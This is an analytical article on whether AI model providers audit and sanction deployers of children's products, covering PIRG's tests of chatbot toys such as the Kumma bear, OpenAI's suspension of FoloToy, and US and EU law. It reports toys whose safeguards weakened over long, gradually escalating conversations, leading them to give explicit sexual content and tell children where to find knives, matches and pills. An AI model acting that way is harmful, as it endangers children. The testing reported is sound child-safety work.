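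Testing the toy itself avoids these problems. An auditor can buy one in a shop, set the child's age to five and ask it about matches, baths and secrets. This requires no stored conversations, so it works even if the toymaker has zero data retention or gets the model through Amazon. PIRG and Common Sense Media have already tested toys in much this way without the providers' help. The test would also cover things that never reach the API, such as whether the toy discloses that it uses AI, or a filter on the toymaker's server that replaces a bad answer before the child hears it.

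How Anthropic chooses which products to test also matters. If it picked those with the highest violation rates, it would probably find companies whose users asked for prohibited content, but it would be less likely to find a toy that gives small children dangerous advice in a calm, friendly tone. Choosing some products at random from a list of those that serve minors would give such a toy a chance of being tested.

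A good result would also go out of date quickly. The toymaker can rewrite the system prompt or switch to a cheaper model at any time without changing how the bear looks. An auditor would have to test the bear again after such changes, so the toymaker would need to report them or the provider would need to notice them in the traffic.

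## What happens when a deployer breaks the rules?

Providers can respond to a breach by warning the deployer, asking it to add safeguards, slowing its traffic, suspending its access or closing its account. They have wide discretion over which to use and rarely explain their choices in public. The best-known case involving a children's product is OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy, the maker of the Kumma teddy bear, in November 2025.

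### From a warning to a closed account

Anthropic can take these steps gradually with a customer that serves minors, or go straight to a suspension. Throttling limits how many requests a customer can send in a given time. A company that summarises documents overnight might hardly notice, but a child talking to a throttled toy would wait a long time for an answer or hear an error message.

Suspension blocks the customer's requests until the provider lifts it, and termination ends the relationship. Either can affect people who did nothing wrong. A family's talking toy bear may stop working, or a patient may lose a therapy app when they need it most. This is a good reason to give the deployer some notice, which a careful company can use to repair a filter. OpenAI usually gives a week's notice over risky requests to GPT-5, while Google can immediately suspend a cloud customer for breaking its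 age rule. But the product stays in use during the notice period, which is dangerous if it is telling small children where to find matches.

The rules rarely tie a breach to a specific penalty, so a toymaker can't tell from them whether one dangerous answer would lead to an email or a closed account. Providers have some reason to keep the rules vague, since a fixed scale of penalties would let a dishonest customer work out how much it could get away with. But the vagueness also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether a provider treats its customers consistently.

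Anthropic has a help article on warnings and appeals, but its published figures show little about what happens to deployers. In the first half of 2026, it reversed fewer than four bans for every thousand accounts it banned. These totals combine business customers with users of the Claude app, who are almost certainly far more numerous, so they would look much the same whether Anthropic had banned hundreds of deployers for failing to protect children or none. The totals also include only bans, whereas Anthropic would normally start by sending a toymaker a request or a warning.

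### How OpenAI came to suspend FoloToy

PIRG bought four AI toys for its 2025 report by Murray and colleagues, but one of them, Robot MINI, couldn't stay connected to the internet long enough to test. The researchers asked the other three about guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags, and about sex, drugs and violence. They began with short exchanges, then held conversations of ten minutes to an hour, because a chatbot's safeguards often weaken when a user approaches a subject gradually.

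Kumma did worst. On its default model, GPT-4o, it told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while also advising them to ask an adult. When they raised sex or drugs early in a conversation, it usually gave a little information and then changed the subject. In longer conversations it discussed sexual topics in explicit detail and raised new ones itself. The researchers had started some of these exchanges with adult terms, and they acknowledged that a child was unlikely to ask the same questions in the same way, but they were surprised by how readily the bear escalated.

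The other two toys held up better in long conversations. Curio's rocket kept to clear limits on what it would discuss however long the researchers talked. Miko 3 did better partly because it usually treated each question as the start of a new conversation, so the researchers could not lead it step by step towards a forbidden subject. A toymaker can therefore make a toy safer by sending the model less of the earlier conversation, although a child may get bored with a robot that forgets within seconds what they told it.

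Kumma's most widely quoted answer, instructions for lighting a match, came from Mistral Large, not OpenAI's model. The researchers had switched the bear to Mistral Large, which is made by the French company Mistral. Landymore's *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught* described the match instructions and OpenAI's response together without mentioning Mistral, which made it look as if OpenAI had dealt with the match instructions too. OpenAI could cut off its own model, but it had no power over the other models Kumma offered. Landymore's later article, *AI Teddy Bear Back on the Market After Getting Caught*, named Mistral's model but reported no action by the company.

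OpenAI told PIRG before publication that it monitors its services for violations and gives companies some tools to detect harmful content. FoloToy wasn't using OpenAI's filters. The company told PIRG that it had developed its own moderation system, according to Landymore's *Another AI-Powered Children's Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations*.

PIRG's report came out on Thursday 13 November, and on Friday OpenAI confirmed that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. FoloToy had first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but it then stopped selling all its products and announced a "company-wide, end-to-end safety audit".

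OpenAI's model had produced the explicit replies, so the conversations must have passed through a server running it, most likely OpenAI's own. Yet OpenAI announced no action until PIRG published the conversations. OpenAI didn't say in its short statement when it first noticed a problem, so it may already have been looking into FoloToy. A simpler explanation is that it hadn't noticed one. The testers were adults, and in text their questions would have looked like an adult asking about sex, which OpenAI doesn't generally forbid. A reviewer wouldn't have seen the problem without knowing that the answers were coming from a teddy bear.

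OpenAI pointed reporters to its ban on exploiting, endangering or sexualising minors. No child took part in the conversations that PIRG published, so OpenAI seems to have accepted a product's behaviour in a test as enough evidence of a breach. That standard is sensible for toys because it lets a provider act before a child gets hurt, and anyone who buys the toy can collect the evidence.

### Which model did Kumma use when it came back?

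FoloToy resumed sales on Monday 24 November, ten days after OpenAI confirmed the suspension. The company said it had spent "a full week" on review and testing, strengthened its content moderation and added new safety rules through its cloud system. Because most of Kumma's software runs on a server, a change there can reach every bear already sold, much faster than a physical recall. FoloToy could undo the change just as quickly, without any owner knowing. R.J. Cross of PIRG told Landymore that a week seemed rather short, but that it mattered more whether the toys now performed better.

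Reports disagree about which model the bear was using by then. In *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, Landymore found two versions of GPT-5.1, then OpenAI's latest model, on the web page where owners choose a model for Kumma. He couldn't tell which model was the default, and neither company answered when he asked whether OpenAI had lifted the suspension. On 27 November the news agency AFP found a different supplier on FoloToy's website. According to AFP's story, carried by Malay Mail as *Singapore‑based FoloToy’s ‘Kumma’ AI teddy bear back on sale* (2025), the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

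The two reports could both be accurate, because a toy can run on Coze by default and still list GPT-5.1 as an option. Listing a model also doesn't prove that it works. OpenAI later told PIRG that it had not restored FoloToy's access, and OpenAI is in the best position to know, so the headline saying it had was probably wrong. By December, Landymore was stating as fact that Kumma ran on OpenAI's newest models and suggesting that the week-long audit had satisfied OpenAI, which went further than his evidence.

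If FoloToy did move to Coze, OpenAI's suspension kept its models out of the bear but didn't take the bear off the market. FoloToy found another supplier within two weeks and still charged $99. Switching was probably easier for FoloToy than for most toymakers, because it had already built its software to work with several companies' models. If the bear was still using GPT-5.1 through a reseller or another account, the suspension didn't keep OpenAI's models out of it either.

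FoloToy itself decided to stop selling the toys and when to start again. OpenAI did not publish any conditions for restoring FoloToy's access, such as a test by someone outside the company. A parent looking at the bear in the last week of November therefore had only FoloToy's assurance that it was safer.

### The rabbit that failed twice

In December 2025 PIRG published tests of another toy, the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, a plastic rabbit for children aged three and up that cost $84.99 on Amazon. Like Kumma, it discussed sexual topics in detail and introduced some itself, though it took about twenty minutes to reach them, compared with ten for Kumma. One of these conversations had begun with *Peppa Pig* and *The Lion King*.

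The rabbit was said to run on GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model that Kumma used, but nobody seems to have confirmed this. An Alilo spokesperson told NBC News that month that the company was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed review and verification process".

PIRG tested the rabbit again for its 2026 *Trouble in Toyland* report, along with six other toys. Daily Voice reported on 23 November 2026 that the rabbit again gave sexually explicit answers and told the researchers where to find knives, bleach, batteries and plastic bags. PIRG concluded that whatever Alilo had done to fix the toy had "proven insufficient".

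Neither Landymore in 2025 nor Daily Voice in 2026 reported any statement from OpenAI about Alilo's access, or any action against Alilo by OpenAI or another provider. This doesn't prove that nobody acted, because a provider could easily suspend a toymaker without telling anyone. The public knows about FoloToy's suspension because OpenAI confirmed it to PIRG. If Alilo was buying its model through a reseller, OpenAI may not have had an account to close. But the rabbit could hold a conversation in November 2026, and Alilo was charging $4.99 a month for the chatbot, so the company had either kept its original supplier or found another.

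A $120 stuffed panda from GoLabs also failed in 2026. It gave sexually explicit answers, listed ten places in a house to look for knives, and explained step by step how to light a match. As with the rabbit, its safeguards became less reliable as the conversation went on. Daily Voice did not report any action by a provider or identify the model in the panda. Without the model's name, a parent wouldn't know which provider to complain to.

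Kumma was among the toys that did better. It cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones like those in which its safeguards had failed a year earlier.

### Who noticed the problem, and who acted?

PIRG found the faults in Kumma, the Alilo rabbit and the GoLabs panda by buying the toys and talking to them. In Britain, the campaign group Alliance 4 Children tested a plush rabbit from another brand, Luocute, in much the same way. The toy gave sexual responses when an adult spoke to it like a young child, according to Mortimer (2026), in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*. Amazon began removing the toy after the newspaper *Byline Times* asked about it, and the government opened an investigation. The campaigners had found at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing.

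These cases probably make providers look worse at detection than they are, because newspapers cover the toys that PIRG exposes but not the toymakers that a provider catches early and suspends quietly. Still, a provider could have found the same faults by buying the toys and testing them itself.

OpenAI deserves some credit for acting very quickly once PIRG had published. It didn't ask for months of evidence or insist that FoloToy alone was responsible for the bear. Its speed also shows that a provider can skip the gradual steps when it wants to. Landymore observed that OpenAI had acted fast before when questionable uses of its models went viral, and asked what it was doing about those that didn't. Cross welcomed the suspension but called it "far from a systemic fix", since plenty of other AI toys were still on sale.

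OpenAI also had little to lose by cutting off FoloToy, a small company whose bear was embarrassing OpenAI in the press. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI had announced a partnership with Mattel, one of the world's largest toymakers. Landymore asked whether OpenAI would cut off Mattel if one of its toys failed in the same way. OpenAI would have much more to lose, but it would presumably also work more closely with Mattel before launch, which should make such a failure less likely. The FoloToy case doesn't show how a provider would treat a customer as large as Mattel.

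Google's dealings with the company behind Miko 3 raise a similar doubt. Murray and colleagues noted that a Google case study seems to imply that its Gemini model helps provide the safeguards in Miko's products. Google's standard terms bar customers from using Gemini in services for under-18s. Google may have agreed different terms with Miko, or may treat safety filters differently from chatbots. Using Gemini to screen a toy's answers is also probably good for children. But if a provider promotes a use that its published terms appear to forbid, other toymakers will reasonably doubt that it enforces those terms.

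Shops have acted against toys when providers had taken no publicly known action. On the day of the Daily Voice report, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys aimed at or likely to be used by under-16s until independent tests showed they were safe. Amazon started to withdraw many AI toys less than two weeks later, Ulanoff reported.

### Did the suspension make Kumma safer?

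Kumma's story can also be read more favourably, as evidence that suspension works. OpenAI suspended FoloToy, FoloToy reviewed its products, and a year later the bear refused to have the conversations that had caused the scandal. A comparison with Alilo seems to support this reading. Both companies' toys failed in late 2025 and got bad publicity, and both companies promised a review. Only FoloToy is known to have lost its access to a model, and only its toy had improved when PIRG tested them again. Perhaps bad publicity wasn't enough, and toymakers take safety seriously only when a supplier cuts them off.

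This is plausible, but too much else changed at the same time to be sure. FoloToy stopped selling all its products for ten days, which must have cost it money just before Christmas. It also rewrote its safety rules and replaced GPT-4o, either with Coze or with a newer OpenAI model. Landymore suspected that this replacement accounted for most of the improvement FoloToy announced. Any of these changes alone might have improved the bear's behavior. Some might have happened without OpenAI's intervention, since FoloToy had already promised to withdraw Kumma in response to PIRG's findings.

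Two toys are also very few to compare. If suspension made no difference, and any toy that failed one year had an even chance of passing the next, there would still be a one-in-four chance that Kumma would pass and the rabbit would fail. The companies may simply differ in skill or in how much they care about their reputation.

Kumma's good result in 2026 is less certain than it looks. Murray and colleagues warned in 2025 that the toys gave different answers to the same question at different times, and that their report included only a sample of the answers. If a bear still failed in one out of five long conversations, a tester who held three would miss the fault about half the time, and one who held ten would miss it about 11% of the time. A toy that avoids explicit talk may also still give children other kinds of bad answers, as Common Sense Media (2026) found with toys that all had safeguards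 around sensitive topics.

Even if the suspension did help, it matters how. FoloToy may have improved its safeguards to get OpenAI to take it back. In that case, providers should publish what a suspended toymaker must do to return, so that others have the same incentive. Or the bear may have improved because FoloToy switched to a supplier with a more cautious model. Then the improvement was partly luck, because the next toymaker to lose access might choose a cheaper model with weaker safeguards, or download one that no provider monitors.

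A suspension could also deter other toymakers, but there isn't much sign of that so far. The GoLabs panda failed on some of the same questions as Kumma, a year after newspapers around the world had covered Kumma. Two of the seven toys in PIRG's 2026 tests gave sexually explicit answers, compared with one of the three it could fully test for its November 2025 report, but PIRG tested a different selection of toys each year and the numbers are too small to show a trend. A toymaker that has seen only one competitor lose its access, and return to the market within a fortnight, may not think the risk is great.

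A better study would follow a larger group of toys that had failed the same tests, including some whose makers had lost access to a model and some whose makers had kept it. A year later, a tester who didn't know which makers had lost access would examine all the toys again. PIRG could do the testing, but it would need the providers to disclose which toymakers they had suspended, and when.

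## Does the law make providers answer for their customers' products?

Mostly, it doesn't. Lawmakers in the US and Europe have put most duties to protect children from chatbots on deployers. Providers must report child sexual abuse material they know about and, in Europe, tell deployers what their models can and can't do. A provider might also have to pay damages when a customer's product hurts someone, but the best-known US case against a supplier ended in a settlement before any court decided that question.

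| Law | Whom it binds | What it requires | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPPA (US) | Online services for under-13s, and others that know they collect such children's data | Notice to parents, their consent, data security | Yes |
| CSAM reporting law (US) | Online service providers, which can include both provider and deployer | Report known material; no duty to search | Yes |
| SB 243 (California) | Deployers of companion chatbots | Disclosure of AI, a suicide protocol | Since 1 January 2026 |
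| SB 867 (California) | Makers and sellers of toys | No companion chatbots in toys for under-16s | From 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2031 |
| SB 1119 (California) | Deployers of companion chatbots | Age checks or protection for all, risk assessments, audits | Mostly from 1 July 2027 |
| EU AI Act, exploitation ban | Anyone who sells or uses such a system | No harmful exploitation of age or disability | Since 2 February 2025 |
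| EU AI Act, model duties | Providers | Documentation for companies that build on the model | Since 2 August 2025, later for older models |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of products and components, including software | Compensation for harm from defects | For products sold after 9 December 2026 |

### Children's privacy and "actual knowledge"

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) has protected the personal information of under-13s in the US since 2000. A company whose online service is directed to children must tell parents what it collects, get their verifiable consent and keep the information secure. A company with a general audience has these duties only if it has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting information from a child under 13.

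The knowledge test doesn't protect a toymaker, because its product is plainly for children. The provider's position is less clear. It normally processes the child's words on the toymaker's behalf, which leaves the toymaker responsible. But under the COPPA rule of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, a supplier has duties of its own if it actually knows it is collecting personal information directly from users of a children's service. The FTC had in mind advertising networks and plug-ins, whose code runs inside other companies' apps. A model provider could reasonably argue that it collects nothing directly, because the child's words reach it through the toymaker's server, but the FTC might not accept that argument for a toy that exists to pass on what a child says.

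When the FTC adopted this rule in 2013, it said a supplier would probably gain actual knowledge if the children's service told it directly or if one of its own staff recognised that the content was for children. Anthropic asks customers for the first kind of notice at sign-up, and a reviewer who opens a flagged conversation with a talking teddy bear could recognise that the content is for children. OpenAI's older business contract forbids customers to send the personal information of children under 13, so OpenAI can at least blame the customer if the information arrives anyway.

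Toymakers had until 22 April 2026 to comply with stricter FTC rules. They now need a parent's separate consent before disclosing a child's information to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. A talking bear can't answer without sending the child's words to a model, so ordinary consent should cover the conversation. It wouldn't cover using that conversation to train the next model, because the FTC doesn't consider AI training integral. The rules don't cover what the toy tells the child, so a toymaker could comply with them and still sell a bear that tells children where to find knives.

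### The duty to report abuse material

Federal law requires online service providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible after they gain actual knowledge of it. A provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine for a first offence of up to $850,000 if it has at least 100 million monthly users, and up to $600,000 if it has fewer. The statute expressly does not require providers to monitor users or search for such material.

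Congress had a constitutional reason to leave searching voluntary. If the government ordered companies to search their customers' messages, a court might treat the companies as agents of the state, and a defendant could then argue that the search needed a warrant. Evidence from a voluntary search is less open to that challenge. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore scan by choice. A provider that searches has a duty to report what it finds, but the law protects it from most lawsuits over those reports unless it acts recklessly or maliciously.

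### The FTC's questions about companion chatbots

In September 2025 the FTC (2025) ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. The recipients were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how they test for harm before and after launch, how they make money from engagement, and how they enforce their own age limits and terms of service.

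The companies that received the orders must answer them but don't have to change any product. The FTC issued the orders under a power meant for broad studies with no specific law enforcement purpose. It sent them to companies that offer chatbots to consumers, so the questions fit ChatGPT much better than a toy bear that runs on an OpenAI model. A question about enforcing terms of service could still reveal how a provider treats its API customers, if the FTC pursued it.

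More recent federal inquiries have a different focus. In 2026, the FTC opened an investigation into AI risks at several companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). It later subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

### California bans the toys, not the models inside them

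California enacted its first broad companion chatbot law, SB 243, on 13 October 2025, according to the law firm ZwillGen. It binds the "operator", meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in California, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains. The operator must disclose that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would be misled, and have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. An injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)*.

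OpenAI could be an operator when it runs ChatGPT. But if a lonely man downloads a companion app built on an OpenAI model, the app's developer makes the platform available to him. A court could interpret the definition of operator broadly enough to cover the model's supplier, though it doesn't mention suppliers.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed further laws on children and chatbots on 10 September 2026 (Austin, *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids*, 2026). One of them, SB 867, bans making, selling or offering to a retailer any toy that includes a companion chatbot. The enacted text defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16 (GovBuddy, *SB 867*, 2026). The first draft covered toys meant for children aged 12 or under (California Legislature, 2025).

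The text gives no start date, but California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year. This one expires on 1 January 2031, so the usual start date would fit the four-year moratorium announced in *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. Amazon has said it won't sell the toys in California once the ban takes effect, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026).

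Much will depend on the definition of a companion chatbot. The law defines it as a system that adapts its replies to the user, much as a person would, and could satisfy someone's need for company, for instance by seeming human and keeping up a relationship from one conversation to the next. A plush bear that remembers a child's name and asks about yesterday's party clearly qualifies. The maker of a robot that treats every question as a new conversation could argue that its toy sustains no relationship. The law also exempts stand-alone voice assistants, but only if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to elicit emotional responses. A toy that a child takes to bed would have difficulty meeting those conditions.

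SB 867 covers FoloToy, which makes the Kumma bear, and any shop that sells the bear in California. It doesn't cover the company whose model generates the bear's answers, because that company neither makes nor sells the toy. Model providers would have no new duties under the bill, though they would lose some customers.

Critics think the ban goes too far. In *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026), Reason Foundation objected that it would keep useful technology from children and discourage investment. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argued more broadly against blanket bans and age verification, and warned that nearly 100 state bills could produce a patchwork of laws that companies struggle to follow. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented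 harms. SB 867 does penalize toymakers with strong safeguards along with careless ones. But the ban is temporary, and the rabbit that failed PIRG's tests two years in a row suggests that a promise to improve can't always be relied on.

### What SB 1119 will ask of chatbot operators

California's other new chatbot law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), also binds operators, which it defines as anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state. An operator must either determine each user's age, using signals from the device or app store, or give all users the protections meant for children.

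From 1 July 2027, an operator that admits children must assess the risks before it launches or substantially changes a chatbot, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Unless a parent changes the settings, the chatbot can't carry memories between conversations, and a child can use it for at most an hour at a stretch and two hours a day. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to have emotions, expressing romantic interest or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. Miko 3 told the tester it would be very sad if they left, which would be hard to defend under that rule.

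Independent audits must begin by 2029, but operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The exemption covers almost every toymaker and most startups, but not large companies with their own chatbots. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue over breaches of the main safeguards.

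SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties towards users whom an operator knows to be minors, and that deletion has no delayed start date. If it takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the rest of the year's laws, minors in California will have neither the old protections nor most of the new ones for six months. The general duties on disclosure and suicide will still apply during that time.

A small company may also struggle to assess a model it didn't build. It needs to know how the model behaves in long conversations and whether an update will change that behavior. Only the provider can tell it much about either, and SB 1119 doesn't require the provider to help.

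### The EU gives providers a duty towards deployers

The EU AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose models to give documentation to those who build the models into their own systems. The documentation must be good enough for them to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet their own legal duties. It must also cover the provider's acceptable use policies and the technical means of integrating the model. This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. For models already on the market by then, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to fine companies since August 2026.

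A European toymaker can insist on knowing a model's limits before choosing it. But the provider meets its duty to disclose those limits by handing over documents. It doesn't have to test the finished toy or check whether the toymaker reads the documents.

The Act's ban on exploitation has applied since 2 February 2025. It forbids anyone to sell or use an AI system that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour, on purpose or in effect, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture. Microsoft's clause on exploitation uses almost the same words as the ban.

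Most of the failures testers have found would not meet that definition. A toy bear that answers a child's question about matches is dangerous, but it isn't obviously exploiting the child. An AI companion that pleads with a lonely pensioner not to log off comes closer, if someone can show significant harm. The ban also applies to AI systems, meaning finished products, so the toymaker is the more natural target. The Act would call both companies "providers", the toymaker of the toy's AI system and the model company of the model.

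### Garcia and the supplier of a component

Families can also sue under ordinary product liability law, which in the US is mostly state law. In October 2024, Megan Garcia brought such a suit against Character Technologies, its two founders and Google after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had spent months talking to chatbots on the company's app, Character.AI, which lets people converse with invented characters.

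Google didn't run the app, but Garcia alleged that the founders first developed the underlying model while working at Google, that Google contributed intellectual property, and that the app could not have existed without Google's cloud computing. In August 2024, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the technology and rehire the founders.

On 21 May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it "substantially participates" in building the component into the product, and that integration makes the product defective and causes the harm. The court held that Google would not be a component maker merely because the product used technology similar to what Google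 had published. But Garcia had alleged much closer involvement, which was enough for the claim against Google as a component maker to proceed.

The court also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help beyond routine services open to anyone. Internal Google reports had warned that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. The court found that, if Garcia's account was true, these reports could show that Google knew the product was defective.

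The defendants argued that the app was a service rather than a product, and that free speech protected its output. The court treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas the characters expressed. The court was "not prepared" to hold at that early stage that the output was speech.

No jury heard the case. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that a filing of 7 January 2026 showed an agreement that included Google and the founders, and that the defendants also settled four other cases. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies did not disclose the terms and that the filings contain no admission of liability. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties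 90 days to finalise the settlement or ask to reopen it.

The ruling is therefore a weak precedent. At that stage a court must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, and Google denied the central one. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Google told reporters it did not create, design or manage the app "or any component part of it". One federal trial court's reading of Florida law also doesn't bind other courts, though lawyers elsewhere can cite it.

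Google's long relationship with Character Technologies was also unusual. Suppose a child burns herself after a toy bear that runs on OpenAI's API tells her how to light a match. OpenAI sells API access on standard terms to almost anyone with a credit card, and may not know the bear exists. That looks more like a routine service, so a claim based on participation or on aiding and abetting would be much harder to win. It would be easier to win against a provider that had helped design the toy, as OpenAI might with its partner Mattel.

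In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman read the decision as suggesting that any company that lets others build on its model could be strictly liable for the results. He feared that providers would respond by offering only their own products. His reading seems too pessimistic about the participation test, which the court applied to an exceptionally close partnership. His concern is more justified for defective components, because a supplier can be liable for those without helping to build the finished product. The girl's lawyers could argue that a model whose safeguards weaken in long conversations is defective. OpenAI would answer that the model suits adults and that only the toymaker's decision to put it in a bear made it dangerous.

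European law is clearer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. It makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the maker of the finished product if the manufacturer agreed to the integration and the component made the product defective. The injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. The rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so courts have yet to decide when a model counts as defective.

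### Lawsuits and bills that would reach providers

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed coordinated but separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Many of the claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta. A judgment about how OpenAI treats its own users could establish what a careful provider should have foreseen, but it wouldn't settle what OpenAI owes the users of a customer's app.

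Providers may also lack a defence that protected social media companies for decades. Section 230, a 1996 US law, shields online services from liability for what other people post. Courts have rejected that defence for chatbots, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). A chatbot's replies are composed by its maker's own software, so the maker can't easily attribute them to someone else.

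Of the bills in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would affect providers most directly. It would class AI systems as products under federal law and let people sue developers over unsafe design or a failure to warn. The GUARD Act, which Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a month later, would ban minors from using AI companions. Most of its duties fall on whoever offers the chatbot, but it would also penalise anyone who designs or develops one if they know of or recklessly ignore a risk that it will solicit minors for sexual conduct.

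Senators from both parties have since pushed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, mainly because of cyberattacks by AI agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Any bill that the current Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 lapses.

### Does a provider take on more liability by looking?

Several of these rules apply only if a company knows certain facts, which gives a provider's lawyers a reason to be wary of audits. If Anthropic asks a customer about children, it may learn enough for COPPA to apply. If its staff test a toy and write a report on the failures, that report could become evidence in a lawsuit.

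The Garcia order shows how monitoring a customer can expose a provider to liability. The court cited earlier cases about banks that had dealt with fraudsters. Overlooking suspicious activity on an account did not prove that a bank knew of the fraud, even if it should have noticed. But in a case against Wells Fargo, the bank's own investigator had examined the accounts and found unusual activity, which an appeals court accepted as a sign of knowledge. A provider that studies a toymaker's conversations and then does nothing would be in much the same position. Helping the toymaker also carries a risk, since a provider that supplies a child-safety prompt and reviews the design has participated more in the product than one that only sells API access.

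In the 1990s, a US court held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's defamatory post partly because it moderated its message boards. Another court had cleared CompuServe, which didn't review what people posted. Congress passed Section 230 partly so that companies could moderate without taking on this liability. If chatbots fall outside Section 230, providers have no equally broad protection.

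Staying ignorant is still a poor defence against most claims. Negligence depends on what a company should have foreseen, and strict product liability doesn't depend on knowledge. In Garcia, the court held that a company owes a duty of care when it creates a foreseeable risk that it can control. After newspapers around the world reported on Kumma in November 2025, no provider could credibly claim that it couldn't foresee a toy discussing sex with a child. Providers can also control part of the risk by cutting off the toymaker's access. In some areas of law, US courts treat a company as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it.

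A provider that doesn't audit its customers also gives up the chance to prevent the injury, and prevention is the surest way to avoid a lawsuit. A provider takes the greatest risk when it audits a customer, finds a problem and does nothing about it. A provider that audits toymakers therefore needs to decide beforehand who will act on the results and how quickly.

Some of the newer laws reduce the legal advantage of not knowing. Under SB 1119, an operator's duties no longer depend on knowing that a user is a minor, so an operator that doesn't check ages must protect everyone as if they were children. It also requires operators to look for risks before launch. The EU's exploitation ban covers unintended harmful effects. Its liability rules give component makers a reason to test, since they may have to pay for a defect whether or not they knew of it. The US law on CSAM leaves searching optional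 but protects those who report what they find.

COPPA still gives a general-audience company a reason not to ask whether its users are children, because its duties depend on "actual knowledge". The COPPA 2.0 bill that senators introduced in 2025 would extend that term to knowledge fairly implied by objective circumstances. A provider that had sold access to "PIRG AI Toy Inc." could then hardly claim not to know that children were involved. This change would make it harder to benefit from not looking, but none of these laws offers reduced liability to a provider that audits a customer's toy and gets its faults fixed.

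## Could providers police their customers more closely, and at what cost?

Providers could check toys and other products made for children much more closely, and the checks would cost little compared with the products' prices. It is less certain how many children this would protect, because a toymaker that dislikes the checks can get a model from someone else.

### Who should do the checking?

R.J. Cross of PIRG told Landymore that AI companies are "leaving child safety up to unvetted third parties and walking away". Rachel Franz of Fairplay goes further and sees "no place for AI toys in children's lives" (Verghese, *Breaking News*, 2026, a Fairplay press release). If she is right, better vetting would only improve products that shouldn't exist. Anthropic and OpenAI reply that protecting users is the deployer's job, because the deployer designs the product and knows who will use it.

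An old idea in the economics of accident law is to give the duty of preventing harm to whoever can do it at the lowest cost. Here, that would split the duty between providers and their customers. A toymaker can block discussion of knives more easily than a provider that also serves people who cook. But only the provider can retrain a model whose safeguards weaken in long conversations, and doing so would help every customer.

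The harder case is a toymaker that could prevent the harm cheaply and doesn't. PIRG said in December 2025 that it was "obvious toy companies are putting some guardrails in place" but that these varied in effectiveness (*Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*). Buyers can't easily tell which toys have effective guardrails. In an open letter, Fairplay and PIRG complained that companies reveal too little about which models they use, how they test their toys and what safeguards they add (Fairplay, *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies*). Somebody has to find the careless toymakers, and the provider and the shop are both well placed to do it.

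### Are there too many customers to check?

A large provider has far too many customers to examine every product by hand. As an illustration of where the limit might lie, suppose a specialist spends ten hours reviewing a product, at $100 an hour. If the provider earns a 30% margin, it recovers the $1,000 only if the customer spends more than $3,333 a year. It would recover the cost of a $20 automated test from a customer who spends about $67 a year.

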